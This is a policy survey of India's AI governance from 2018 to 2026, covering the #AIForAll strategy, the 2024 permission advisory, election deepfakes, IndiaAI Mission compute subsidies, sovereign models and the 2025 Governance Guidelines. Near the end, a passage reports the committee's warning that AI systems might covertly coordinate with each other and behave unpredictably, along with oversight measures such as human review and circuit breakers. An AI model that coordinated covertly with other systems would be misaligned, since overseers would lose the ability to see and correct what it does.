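# India's AI policy, 2018 to 2026

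## 2018 to mid-2024: from the #AIForAll strategy to the permission advisory

India's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of a national strategy, several public spending programmes and rules for online platforms. India has no AI statute. The central government began the policy in June 2018 with a discussion paper under the slogan #AIForAll. It has since funded computing power and Indian-built models, imposed duties on platforms that carry AI-generated content, and developed a foreign policy that covers AI summits and talks on autonomous weapons.

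Several bodies share responsibility for AI policy, with very unequal powers. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote the 2018 strategy but has no power to make binding rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes binding rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, the main Indian law on online services. Sector regulators enforce their own rules whether or not a firm uses AI. The insurance regulator opened a sandbox for new technology in 2019, and the Reserve Bank of India announced a committee on AI in finance in December 2024, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

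These bodies have not always agreed. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and found that the government had swung since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". MeitY favoured light regulation, while an official who helped to frame AI policy complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. Mohanty and Sahu also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence, because their mandates span ministries.

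### #AIForAll and the money for it

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the job of setting up a national AI programme. That June, NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It deliberately left out execution and cost, pending wider consultation, and offered the document as an "essential pre-read".

The #AIForAll strategy's central argument is economic. Companies adopt AI where it is profitable, which in India meant banks and manufacturers first. In farming or rural medicine, much of the benefit goes to people other than the investor, so private investment alone will be too low and the state has to lead. NITI Aayog therefore picked five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. Agriculture is the clearest example. A McKinsey analysis had put it in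 the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and NITI Aayog saw that ranking as a likely reason companies were staying away.

The strategy also gave India a role abroad, as an "AI Garage" for 40% of the world. Developers would build tools for Indian conditions, such as one for diagnosing tuberculosis early, and then take them to countries in Africa or South East Asia with similar problems. The plan involved adapting technology more than inventing it. NITI Aayog conceded that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI and hoped to benefit from starting late.

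The #AIForAll strategy proposed two tiers of research centres. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research at the leading technical institutes, for ₹50–100 crore each (a crore is 10 million). International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn that research into products under industry leadership, each with ₹200–500 crore of public and private seed money over five years. Both would use AIRAWAT, a shared cloud computing facility of 100 "AI petaflops", modelled on a Japanese machine. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

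In May 2019 NITI Aayog requested ₹7,500 crore for AIRAWAT, five COREs and 20 ICTAIs, Entrackr reported. An unnamed official said that the government's expenditure committee had cleared ₹7,000 crore, to last until 2024–25, according to Analytics India Magazine. The plan had already been delayed, which Kumar, writing for the trade site Analytics Insight, attributed to a dispute between NITI Aayog and MeitY over which of them should house the national AI centre.

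What the state eventually paid for was smaller and later. AIRAWAT does exist. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes a proof of concept of 200 AI petaflops, double the original proposal, which took 75th place on the 2023 Top500 list of supercomputers. By November 2024 it had slipped to 136th, at 8.5 petaflops, in figures given to the Parliament of India. (The speeds differ so much because AI petaflops count quick, low-precision arithmetic, while the Top500 test demands high precision.)

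The research centres took longer still. In October 2024 the government announced three, for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, with a total of ₹990 crore, according to the Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI* (2024). The average of ₹330 crore each was well within the range NITI Aayog had suggested for an ICTAI, but NITI Aayog had asked for twenty of them. Spending reached the scale of the 2019 request only with the IndiaAI Mission of March 2024, which is a MeitY programme.

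### Seven principles and an airport

NITI Aayog meanwhile turned to ethics, where it needed no budget. It published principles for responsible AI in February 2021 and a companion paper on putting them into practice that August, both with the World Economic Forum, as ORF's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll* recounts. There are seven principles:

1. safety and reliability
2. equality
3. inclusivity and non-discrimination
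4. privacy and security
5. transparency
6. accountability
7. the protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The August paper divided the follow-up between government, companies and research institutes, and argued that regulation should increase with the risk of the use. None of this was binding. The principles' practical value depended on whether they would change decisions about actual systems, and in November 2022 NITI Aayog tested them on one.

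NITI Aayog chose DigiYatra, the civil aviation ministry's scheme for boarding domestic flights by face recognition. Passengers register through an app, and cameras at the airport match their faces to their bookings. Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* explains that those who prefer not to use the scheme can show documents to a security officer instead. NITI Aayog's draft treated signing up as voluntary agreement to the temporary collection and use of data, which had to comply with the Information Technology Act and its 2011 data rules, according to Greater Kashmir's *NITI Aayog seeks clarity from Govt on Digi Yatra data privacy*. The draft also urged the government to pass a data protection law soon, with strict standards for biometric data. A later version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), has annexes on the constitutional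 right to privacy and on how such systems fail, for example because operators are poorly trained or images are deliberately altered.

These recommendations are sensible, but they address an easy case. The DigiYatra analysis relies mostly on consent, and the hard uses of face recognition are those where nobody asks for consent. MediaNama reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, raised this objection during the consultation, criticising NITI Aayog for neglecting the threat from police use.

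Police were already using face recognition by then. In March 2020 Amit Shah, the home minister, told the lower house of Parliament that the software had helped police identify more than 1,100 people after the riots in north-east Delhi that February. Officers had loaded it with photographs from voter cards and driving licences. People had supplied these to vote or drive, and had no chance to refuse the new use. A false match in a riot investigation can lead to an arrest, whereas a passenger whom the airport system fails to recognise can take her ticket to the counter.

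### The Data Protection Act

In August 2023, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the law that NITI Aayog had asked for. The Act's exceptions matter more for AI than its rules, which make consent the usual basis for handling personal data, list permitted uses that don't need consent, and set up a Data Protection Board to hear complaints and impose penalties.

Section 3 of the Act exempts personal data that the person it describes has made public, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. A company that collects a blogger's own public posts to train a language model therefore has no obligations to her under the Act for those posts. A photograph of her that a friend posted is not exempt on that ground, because she did not publish it herself. The exemption is generous to AI companies, but they cannot fully rely on it because a developer collecting millions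 of pages has no practical way to tell the two kinds of data apart.

Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the Act by notification, on grounds that include security and public order. It also lifts most of the Act's duties when someone processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. The Delhi police search would easily fall under this second exemption, so the law that NITI Aayog wanted as a safeguard for face recognition would protect airline passengers more than the people police search for.

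It was also slow to take effect. The government issued the detailed rules and a staggered timetable only in November 2025. The provisions creating the Board took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw permission, were to follow after a year, and the main duties on companies, along with the exemptions, after eighteen months, in May 2027. Until then the 2011 rules remain in force, and they apply to companies but not to the police.

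### The permission advisory of March 2024

MeitY's first attempt to control AI models directly grew out of a dispute over one chatbot answer. In February 2024 a user of X showed that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had been asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and had replied that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini had reportedly given no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, declared the reply a violation of India's platform rules and of criminal law. Google said that it had worked to fix the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar answered that platforms were not exempt from the law.

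The rules he had in mind govern intermediaries, the Act's term for services that store or transmit other people's content. An intermediary is not liable for what its users post if it exercises due diligence, for example by telling them not to share unlawful material or misinformation. A chatbot may not be an intermediary, since it composes the text itself. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when officials applied them to AI. But Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, a commentary for an Indian law firm, assumed that ChatGPT was an intermediary.

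On 1 March the ministry sent out an advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It made these demands of "all intermediaries or platforms":

- They had to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and label the output as possibly fallible.
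- Their systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of the electoral process.
- Where their tools could produce deepfakes or misinformation, the output should carry a permanent label or identifier from which its origin could be traced.
- They had to comply at once and report to the ministry within 15 days.

The permission requirement had almost no legal or practical basis. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that the text cited no provision giving the ministry power to demand prior approval, and that an advisory in Indian law only explains existing duties. No law defined "under-tested" or "unreliable" either. Tripathy added that India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model had passed, and that MeitY had not explained how to apply for permission. Even the most widely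 used models make mistakes, so on a literal reading nearly every model needed permission.

Still, companies could not safely ignore the advisory. MeitY had tied it to the due diligence rules and repeated the threat of prosecution, and a platform that loses its protection is liable for what its users post. In Tripathy's view, the advisory might not be binding by itself, but ignoring it could breach binding rules.

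Founders objected at once. Sinha quotes one complaint that the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and favours giants who can afford testing and approval. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. Later that day he described permission as a kind of insurance that could protect a platform from liability if an experimental model caused harm. Sinha found this explanation harder to follow than the original advisory. He could see no law that let the government offer such protection, and he asked why startups should be denied it if it was a benefit.

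On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that no longer required permission. Companies could offer untested models if they warned users that the output might be unreliable, and the ministry relaxed the reporting duty, according to the Indian law firm JSA (2024). The ministry kept the clauses on bias, elections and traceable labels. It is unclear whether the scope shrank. JSA read the new text as covering all intermediaries and platforms, but Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry had sent it to eight large social media companies. Tripathy advised every intermediary to take note.

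An official later told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. If that is right, MeitY had lost an argument within the government more than it had changed its mind. The permission rule lasted two weeks, but the labelling clause returned as a binding rule in 2026.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

The advisory addressed elections because India was due to vote between 19 April and 1 June 2024, and the World Economic Forum had just ranked it first for the risk from misinformation. On 6 May, the Election Commission told parties not to circulate deepfakes and to remove any within three hours of being notified. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither this instruction nor MeitY's advisory had statutory force.

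Researchers and fact-checkers who looked for a flood of deepfakes during the 2024 election did not find one. Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University, who studies WhatsApp in India, told reporters during the voting that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. Fact-checkers in the same report, BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, described most of the false material as ordinary footage with misleading cuts or captions. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines suspicious clips that the public sends to a tipline, told the World Economic Forum (2024) that it had seen many cheapfakes, and fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic audio tracks.

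This evidence is incomplete, because people choose what to send to tiplines and private WhatsApp groups are hard to sample. The most systematic count, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, covered about 2,000 viral items from more than 1,000 groups in rural India and found very little AI content. But his volunteers came from three villages, and he collected the items between August and October 2023, half a year before the voting. Garimella and Chauchard (2024) drew on about two million WhatsApp messages in *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* and still regarded AI-generated political content as an urgent concern. A small share of AI content also does not prove that its effect was small. Gilles Verniers, a political scientist, told the Reuters Institute before the vote that social scientists were not yet measuring how deepfakes affected the campaign.

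Even so, the findings give little support to the permission rule. Recut footage needs no AI model, so requiring approval for models could not have stopped it. The synthetic voices came at least partly from ElevenLabs, a commercial service that banned several users after the Deepfakes Analysis Unit reported them. A cloned voice deceives people because the software works well, so a rule aimed at "unreliable" models would have targeted the wrong problem.

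The parties openly produced much of the AI content in the campaign. They used AI for speeches in several languages, personalised video messages to voters and lifelike videos of dead leaders. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, found that people working against propaganda had expected deceptive deepfakes of candidates but saw relatively few among a much wider range of uses.

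Labels might have helped voters with some of that material, but they would have helped less when a politician disowned a real recording. In 2023 P. Thiagarajan, a minister in Tamil Nadu, said that two audio clips in which he appeared to accuse his own party of corruption were AI fabrications. Independent experts who examined the clips for the news site Rest of World concluded that someone might have tampered with the first and that the second was authentic.

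## 2024 to 2026: public computing power and Indian models

In March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore. MeitY runs it through a unit called IndiaAI. The Mission revived NITI Aayog's proposal for shared computing. It also pays Indian organisations to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. This went further than the 2018 strategy, which had mostly planned to adapt technology developed by others.

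In a reply to Parliament, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the ministry divided the money among seven "pillars":

| Pillar | Purpose | Budget (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to at least 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971 |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,943 |
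| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and training labs | 883 |
| Application Development | AI tools for public needs such as farming and health | 689 |
| Datasets Platform | Better access to public sector data | 200 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Governance tools and the IndiaAI Safety Institute | 20 |

The remaining ₹103 crore covers overheads, which therefore get five times as much as safety.

The Mission has been slow to spend this money. In 2024–25 it spent ₹19.24 crore of an original budget of ₹552 crore (Menon, *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, 2026). The government cut the next year's allotment from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and by December 2025 the Mission had spent ₹256.86 crore of it. MeitY then asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half. Officials told a parliamentary committee that setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines had taken time (ThePrint, *MeitY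 failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives*, 2026). That explains the slow spending in 2024–25 better than in 2025–26, because MeitY had suppliers and prices for its GPUs by January 2025.

The computing subsidies promised are much larger than those paid, and published accounts sometimes confuse the two. In February 2026, the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* put the computing subsidies already disbursed at over ₹1,100 crore. But IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore for all purposes by 9 February, according to a parliamentary reply cited on the website veda.ng, so most of the ₹1,100 crore must have been promised but not yet paid.

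### How the GPU scheme works

Private cloud companies, rather than the Mission, buy most of the chips, and the state helps users rent them. MeitY invited offers in August 2024. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical check, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The lowest bid for each type of chip became the rate, and other companies could supply that chip only if they matched it. One version of Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used to train models, went for ₹170 an hour, against a listed market price of ₹480. A second round in May 2025 cut the rate to ₹153. The average across all chips after three rounds was about ₹115 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

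Startups, researchers, small companies and public bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. If IndiaAI approves, the Mission pays up to 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest. With the full subsidy, the ₹153 H100 should cost a user about ₹92 an hour, the price the government gave Parliament in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Ministers more often quote the average price after subsidy, about ₹65, which includes many cheap chips poorly suited to training large models. Nvidia's newer B200 cost ₹323 an hour before subsidy in the second round, according to the price tables in MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

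The government prefers to measure progress by the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning those that companies have agreed to supply, whether or not they are installed or running. This number passed the original target of 10,000 in the first round, reached 34,333 in May 2025 and stood at 38,231 in March 2026 (IANS, 2026). By June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 GPUs, roughly half the number approved, according to Outlook Business's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*.

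If all 38,231 GPUs ran throughout the year, they would supply about 335 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip). At ₹115 an hour, this would cost about ₹3,850 crore, of which a 40% subsidy would cover ₹1,540 crore. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.318 million hours (93.18 lakh) for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is less than 3% of what the pool could supply in a year.

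This comparison makes the pool look more idle than it is, because the 9.3 million hours almost certainly exclude the biggest users. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, received 4,096 H100s for a reported six months. That alone is nearly 18 million hours, about twice the total for all 237 projects. A letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises, is a better guide. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. MeitY has not published these figures.

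In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were waiting three to six months for chips. These reports can both be right, because the waiting companies, such as the payments firm Juspay, were mostly trying to get their own GPUs, while the Mission offers rented time to applicants it has approved. Takshashila had warned in 2025 that difficult eligibility rules would leave the Mission's pool underused.

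MeitY responded by taking on more of the risk of idle chips. It had invited offers of up to 15,000 recent GPUs earlier in 2026, and in October it sought another 10,000, including 3,000 for the government's own use. It promised to guarantee use for up to five years, in phases, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). An official said the state would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and give it out as users applied. Buying all five years of time on the other 7,000 GPUs would cost about ₹3,500 crore at the average rate, or three-quarters of the Mission's computing budget. Recent chips cost more than the average. The guarantee should attract suppliers, but it doesn't make approval easier for users. Officials also plan to let suppliers sell spare time abroad at commercial prices.

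### Choosing and paying the model builders

The Mission's other large investment is in "sovereign" models, foundation models that Indian organisations build in India with state support. MeitY opened a call for proposals in January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. Assessors considered each team's experience, technical plan, data, budget and proposed uses, and the models had to be trained on Indian datasets. MeitY chose Sarvam in April, three more startups (Soket, Gnani and Gan) in May, and another eight teams in September. All 20 proposals that the government now supports come from these 12 teams. Twelve are for large models and eight are for small ones. The teams keep the intellectual property.

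Press accounts disagree about how much of the builders' computing the state pays for. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that it pays for everything, but the same article puts Sarvam's subsidy at 40% of the cost, or ₹98.68 crore out of ₹246.71 crore. The state probably gives 40% as a grant and covers the other 60% in return for equity. The government received debentures from Sarvam that must convert into shares, and officials expected these to become a stake of 1–2%, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Investors valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion in June 2026. At that price, the 60% share of the bill, ₹148 crore, would buy a little over 1% of the company, while the 40% share would buy less.

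This is a reasonable deal for the public. If Sarvam succeeds, the state recovers some of its money, and its small stake gives it little power to interfere.

### What the builders have produced

Sarvam originally planned an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and a rough measure of a model's size. Its earlier models had 2 billion and 24 billion, and it had built the larger one on an open model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it released two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which makes them cheaper to run. Sarvam says that it trained the smaller one on about 16 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and that both models work in all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution.

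That is close to what Sarvam promised, and it took less than a year. The quality of the models is harder to establish. At launch Sarvam compared the larger one mainly with open models of similar size, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and not with the strongest commercial systems. In November 2026 an official said that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). He named no test, so the percentage means very little. The Takshashila Institution judged in February that the best reasoning still came from American and Chinese labs.

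BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, got by far the largest award, ₹989 crore, which is four times the full cost of Sarvam's chips. Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*, reports that most of it will go to computing and less than a quarter to staff, data and overheads. BharatGen's first language model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi. It came out before the award, so it is little evidence of what the money will achieve. A successor with 17 billion parameters followed in February 2026 and covers all 22 languages. BharatGen also makes speech models, because many of the people it wants to reach cannot read well.

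Chariot Artificial Intelligence, a smaller team that launched its Chariot-1 models in November 2026, worked on how models divide Indian text into tokens. Software designed around English tends to break Indian scripts into many tiny tokens, so the same sentence takes more computing to process in Tamil than in English. Chariot's method represents 1,012 characters from 12 scripts with 350 shared letters, which also helps a model apply what it learns in one language to another. The company reports that Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser, and that performance in Indian languages improves by 5–8% for the same computing (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

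Other teams are further behind. Soket has released a model called EKA-1, and ZenteiQ has released two small models. Officials told Business Standard in November that five of the selected companies, including Gnani and Tech Mahindra, expected to need another 12 to 15 months.

Much of the groundwork for AI in Indian languages predates the Mission. AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, collects speech and text in Indian languages and publishes open datasets and translation models. Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, also co-founded the lab. Bhashini, a government platform launched in July 2022, uses such work to provide translation and speech services that public bodies can add to their websites and apps. The Press Information Bureau says Bhashini combines over 350 models, supports more than 36 languages and has over 450 active customers. Services like these can help a farmer ask about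 a subsidy aloud in her own language, even if India never has a frontier model.

Krutrim, the AI company of Ola's founder Bhavish Aggarwal, tried to build Indian models with private money. In January 2024 investors valued it at $1 billion, which made it India's first AI unicorn. It released several models, but in 2025 it dismissed many of its language specialists and turned towards selling cloud services. Krutrim is not among the twelve teams the Mission supports.

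### Foreign chips and foreign capital

Every sovereign model so far depends on foreign hardware. The Mission's suppliers offer GPUs and similar chips from the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, and the government has told Parliament that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", as News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) reports.

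India's supply of advanced chips is vulnerable to changes in US export policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including India, could import. The closest US allies were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

India has tried to protect its access to chips through agreements with the United States. The two governments launched the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in January 2023 to cooperate on chips, AI and defence technology. Trump and Modi replaced it in February 2025 with TRUST, which included a plan to make it easier to build American AI infrastructure in India. Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and the minerals they need, did not include India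 until February 2026. These agreements make another cap less likely, but none guarantees India a supply of chips.

India's own chip industry won't supply AI training chips soon. The India Semiconductor Mission, begun in 2021, has a planned budget of ₹76,000 crore and pays half the cost of approved plants. By August 2026 the government had approved 12 projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore in committed investment, and three had begun commercial production. Nine of the first ten projects are plants that assemble and test chips. The other, Tata Electronics' factory at Dholera in Gujarat, will make chips, but it will use processes several generations too old for AI training.

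Spending on this scheme has also fallen short of its budget. According to ThePrint, the government paid out ₹638 crore of ₹3,816 crore in 2024–25 and ₹2,885 crore of ₹4,300 crore in 2025–26. MeitY's explanation is more convincing here than for the IndiaAI Mission, because the state pays only alongside private investment that it has verified. In October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said he could see a route to Indian-designed GPUs for running models, an easier task than training them.

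Private companies have promised far more than the government, whose IndiaAI Mission has a total budget of a little over $1 billion. In October 2025, Google announced $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. Microsoft followed in December with $17.5 billion and Amazon with $35 billion. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Reliance promised $110 billion and the Adani Group $100 billion.

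The pledges shouldn't be added together, because they run over different periods, in Adani's case to 2035, and Amazon's also covers its other Indian businesses. None of them is a record of money spent. AM Intelligence, a company in the same group as the renewable energy producer Greenko, has gone beyond a pledge and placed a binding order for 9,000 Nvidia systems. Business Standard's *Data centre firm AM Intelligence orders 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin systems* (2026) describes the order as part of an $8 billion plan.

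The central government encourages such projects with a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services from Indian data centres. States compete for the projects by offering land, power and tax concessions. Gujarat has also opened its own shared GPU service for public bodies and selected startups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). These measures will put more chips in India, but many will belong to foreign companies that remain subject to American law.

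### Models or applications?

Critics of the sovereign model programme argue that India should leave foundation models to others and spend its money on using them. They argue that training is expensive, models become outdated within months, and hospitals and banks care more about whether a tool works than where it comes from. The 2026 budget speech, which mentioned AI about 11 times, also stressed its use in farming, schools and public services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026). The Mission's spending has instead favoured model builders, who had received over 85% of the computing subsidy by Takshashila Institution's calculation.

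In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will pay to collect data in Indian languages. The budget supports his second point, since computing gets 23 times as much as the datasets platform. His first point is weaker because, although the price of a given amount of computing falls, training a competitive model takes more of it each year, and the companies queueing for GPUs in October 2026 could not get them within a reasonable time.

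Supporters of the programme reply that India needs models that nobody can take away. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen, says its first aim is guaranteed access to such models. In November 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to press critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models, and that it might tell some central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether.

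This is a good argument against sending military data to an American company's servers, but a weaker one for training models from scratch. A ministry can download an open foreign model and run it on its own machines, where the developer can neither read the data nor switch the model off. However, the developer can stop publishing new versions, and an outsider cannot easily check a finished model for hidden flaws. To be able to replace such a model, a country needs people who have trained one, and Sarvam and BharatGen now employ some. But a ban on foreign frontier models would also apply to work such as finding flaws in military software, where a weaker model misses flaws that an attacker's model may find.

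## 2025 and 2026: from voluntary guidelines towards an AI law

After withdrawing the permission rule of March 2024, MeitY turned to safety research and voluntary guidelines. In November 2025, a committee it had appointed advised that India did not yet need a separate AI law. MeitY then made one set of binding rules, on AI-generated images, audio and video. Less than a year after the committee's advice, the minister responsible said it was time to regulate.

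### A safety institute without a laboratory

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI) in January 2025. It has no enforcement powers and no central laboratory. Vaishnaw called it "a virtual network of institutions", each with its own problem to solve, such as deepfake detection at IIT Jodhpur, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. By July 2026 the Mission's safety pillar, which also funds AISI, was supporting 13 projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and risk assessment.

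A network suits this kind of research because the universities already employ the researchers. It is less suited to testing frontier models, which requires money, a permanent team, secure computers and developers willing to give access before release. At the Mission's average price, the safety pillar's whole budget of ₹20 crore would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the GPU-hours Sarvam received to train its models.

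### The Governance Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) began with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee's draft received more than 2,500 submissions in 2025, and that July MeitY appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review them. MeitY published the Guidelines on 5 November.

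Most of the members were officials. The others included the lawyer Rahul Matthan, Sharad Sharma of the software industry think tank iSPIRT, and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. No member came from a digital rights group.

The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance, which the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee had published in August 2025:

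1. trust is the foundation
2. people first
3. innovation over restraint
4. fairness and equity
5. accountability
6. understandable by design
7. safety, resilience and sustainability

"Innovation over Restraint" is the only principle that establishes which of two aims regulators should favour. The committee limited it to cases where all other things are equal, but showed the same preference throughout its advice to regulators, telling them to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. Safety, which came first in NITI Aayog's 2021 list of principles, comes last in the new one, and privacy is no longer a separate principle.

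The principle also meant something different in its original setting, where banks encouraged to innovate would still be supervised. The FREE-AI committee wanted banks to adopt board-approved AI policies and report AI failures, and the Reserve Bank can inspect and penalise them. MeitY has no comparable power over companies that develop AI.

The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks if regulators enforced them promptly, and it wanted to amend those laws where they fell short. One of its examples was the ban on revealing the sex of a foetus, which Parliament passed to prevent sex-selective abortion. An AI model that reads scans could also reveal the sex, so the committee asked for a review of that law.

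The committee also wanted Parliament to update the Information Technology Act, which has no clear category for a system that generates its own content. Liability would be "graded" according to what each company did, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. If a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, a hospital that had tested the tool would presumably owe less than one that had not. The committee did not work out how much less, or under which statute.

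The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to learn what harm AI actually does in India. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report failures to it in confidence, without the threat of penalties. This is a good idea, since companies that expect a fine for admitting a mistake tend to keep quiet. (Companies must already report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, within six hours.) But the committee's timetable is in the wrong order. It schedules an Indian system of classifying AI risks for the short term and the database, which is supposed to supply evidence for that system, for the medium term.

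The passage on loss of control is brief. The committee warned that AI systems can develop in unpredictable ways and, elsewhere, that they might covertly coordinate with each other. It recommended that people review important decisions before they take effect. It suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for human review, such as those used in high-speed trading. It also wanted monitoring and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

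These precautions are sensible for a bank or a power grid. They offer much less protection against a model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it, because the committee proposed no tests that a developer must run before release and no capability level at which it must stop.

The committee also favoured what the government calls a techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design. Its main example was a scheme in which people use electronic consent tokens to grant access to their data. Developers could adapt this scheme for AI training. The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that controlling the training data does little to control how people use the finished model.

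### One fraud under existing law

Deepfakes were among the committee's main examples of a harm that existing law can handle. A fraudster might clone a woman's voice from videos she has posted, phone her father and persuade him to transfer money. His use of AI would be no defence. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act punishes using a computer to cheat by impersonation. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code since 2024, punishes impersonation under section 319 and forgery, including of electronic records, under section 336.

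Holding anyone else responsible is harder. If he had posted the clip on a social network, the platform could lose its legal protection by failing to remove it after an official notice, but a phone call leaves nothing to remove. The Data Protection Act would not help the daughter much, because it exempts data that she made public herself. The company that sold the cloning tool probably cannot claim an intermediary's protection, because the committee thought that many systems that generate content did not qualify for it. But lacking that protection is not in itself an offence, and none of the laws the committee cited clearly requires the company to check whose voice a customer is cloning.

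Existing law is therefore adequate for punishing fraudsters the police can find, but much weaker at making the fraud harder to commit. The committee asked for better training for police and prosecutors, which would help with punishment.

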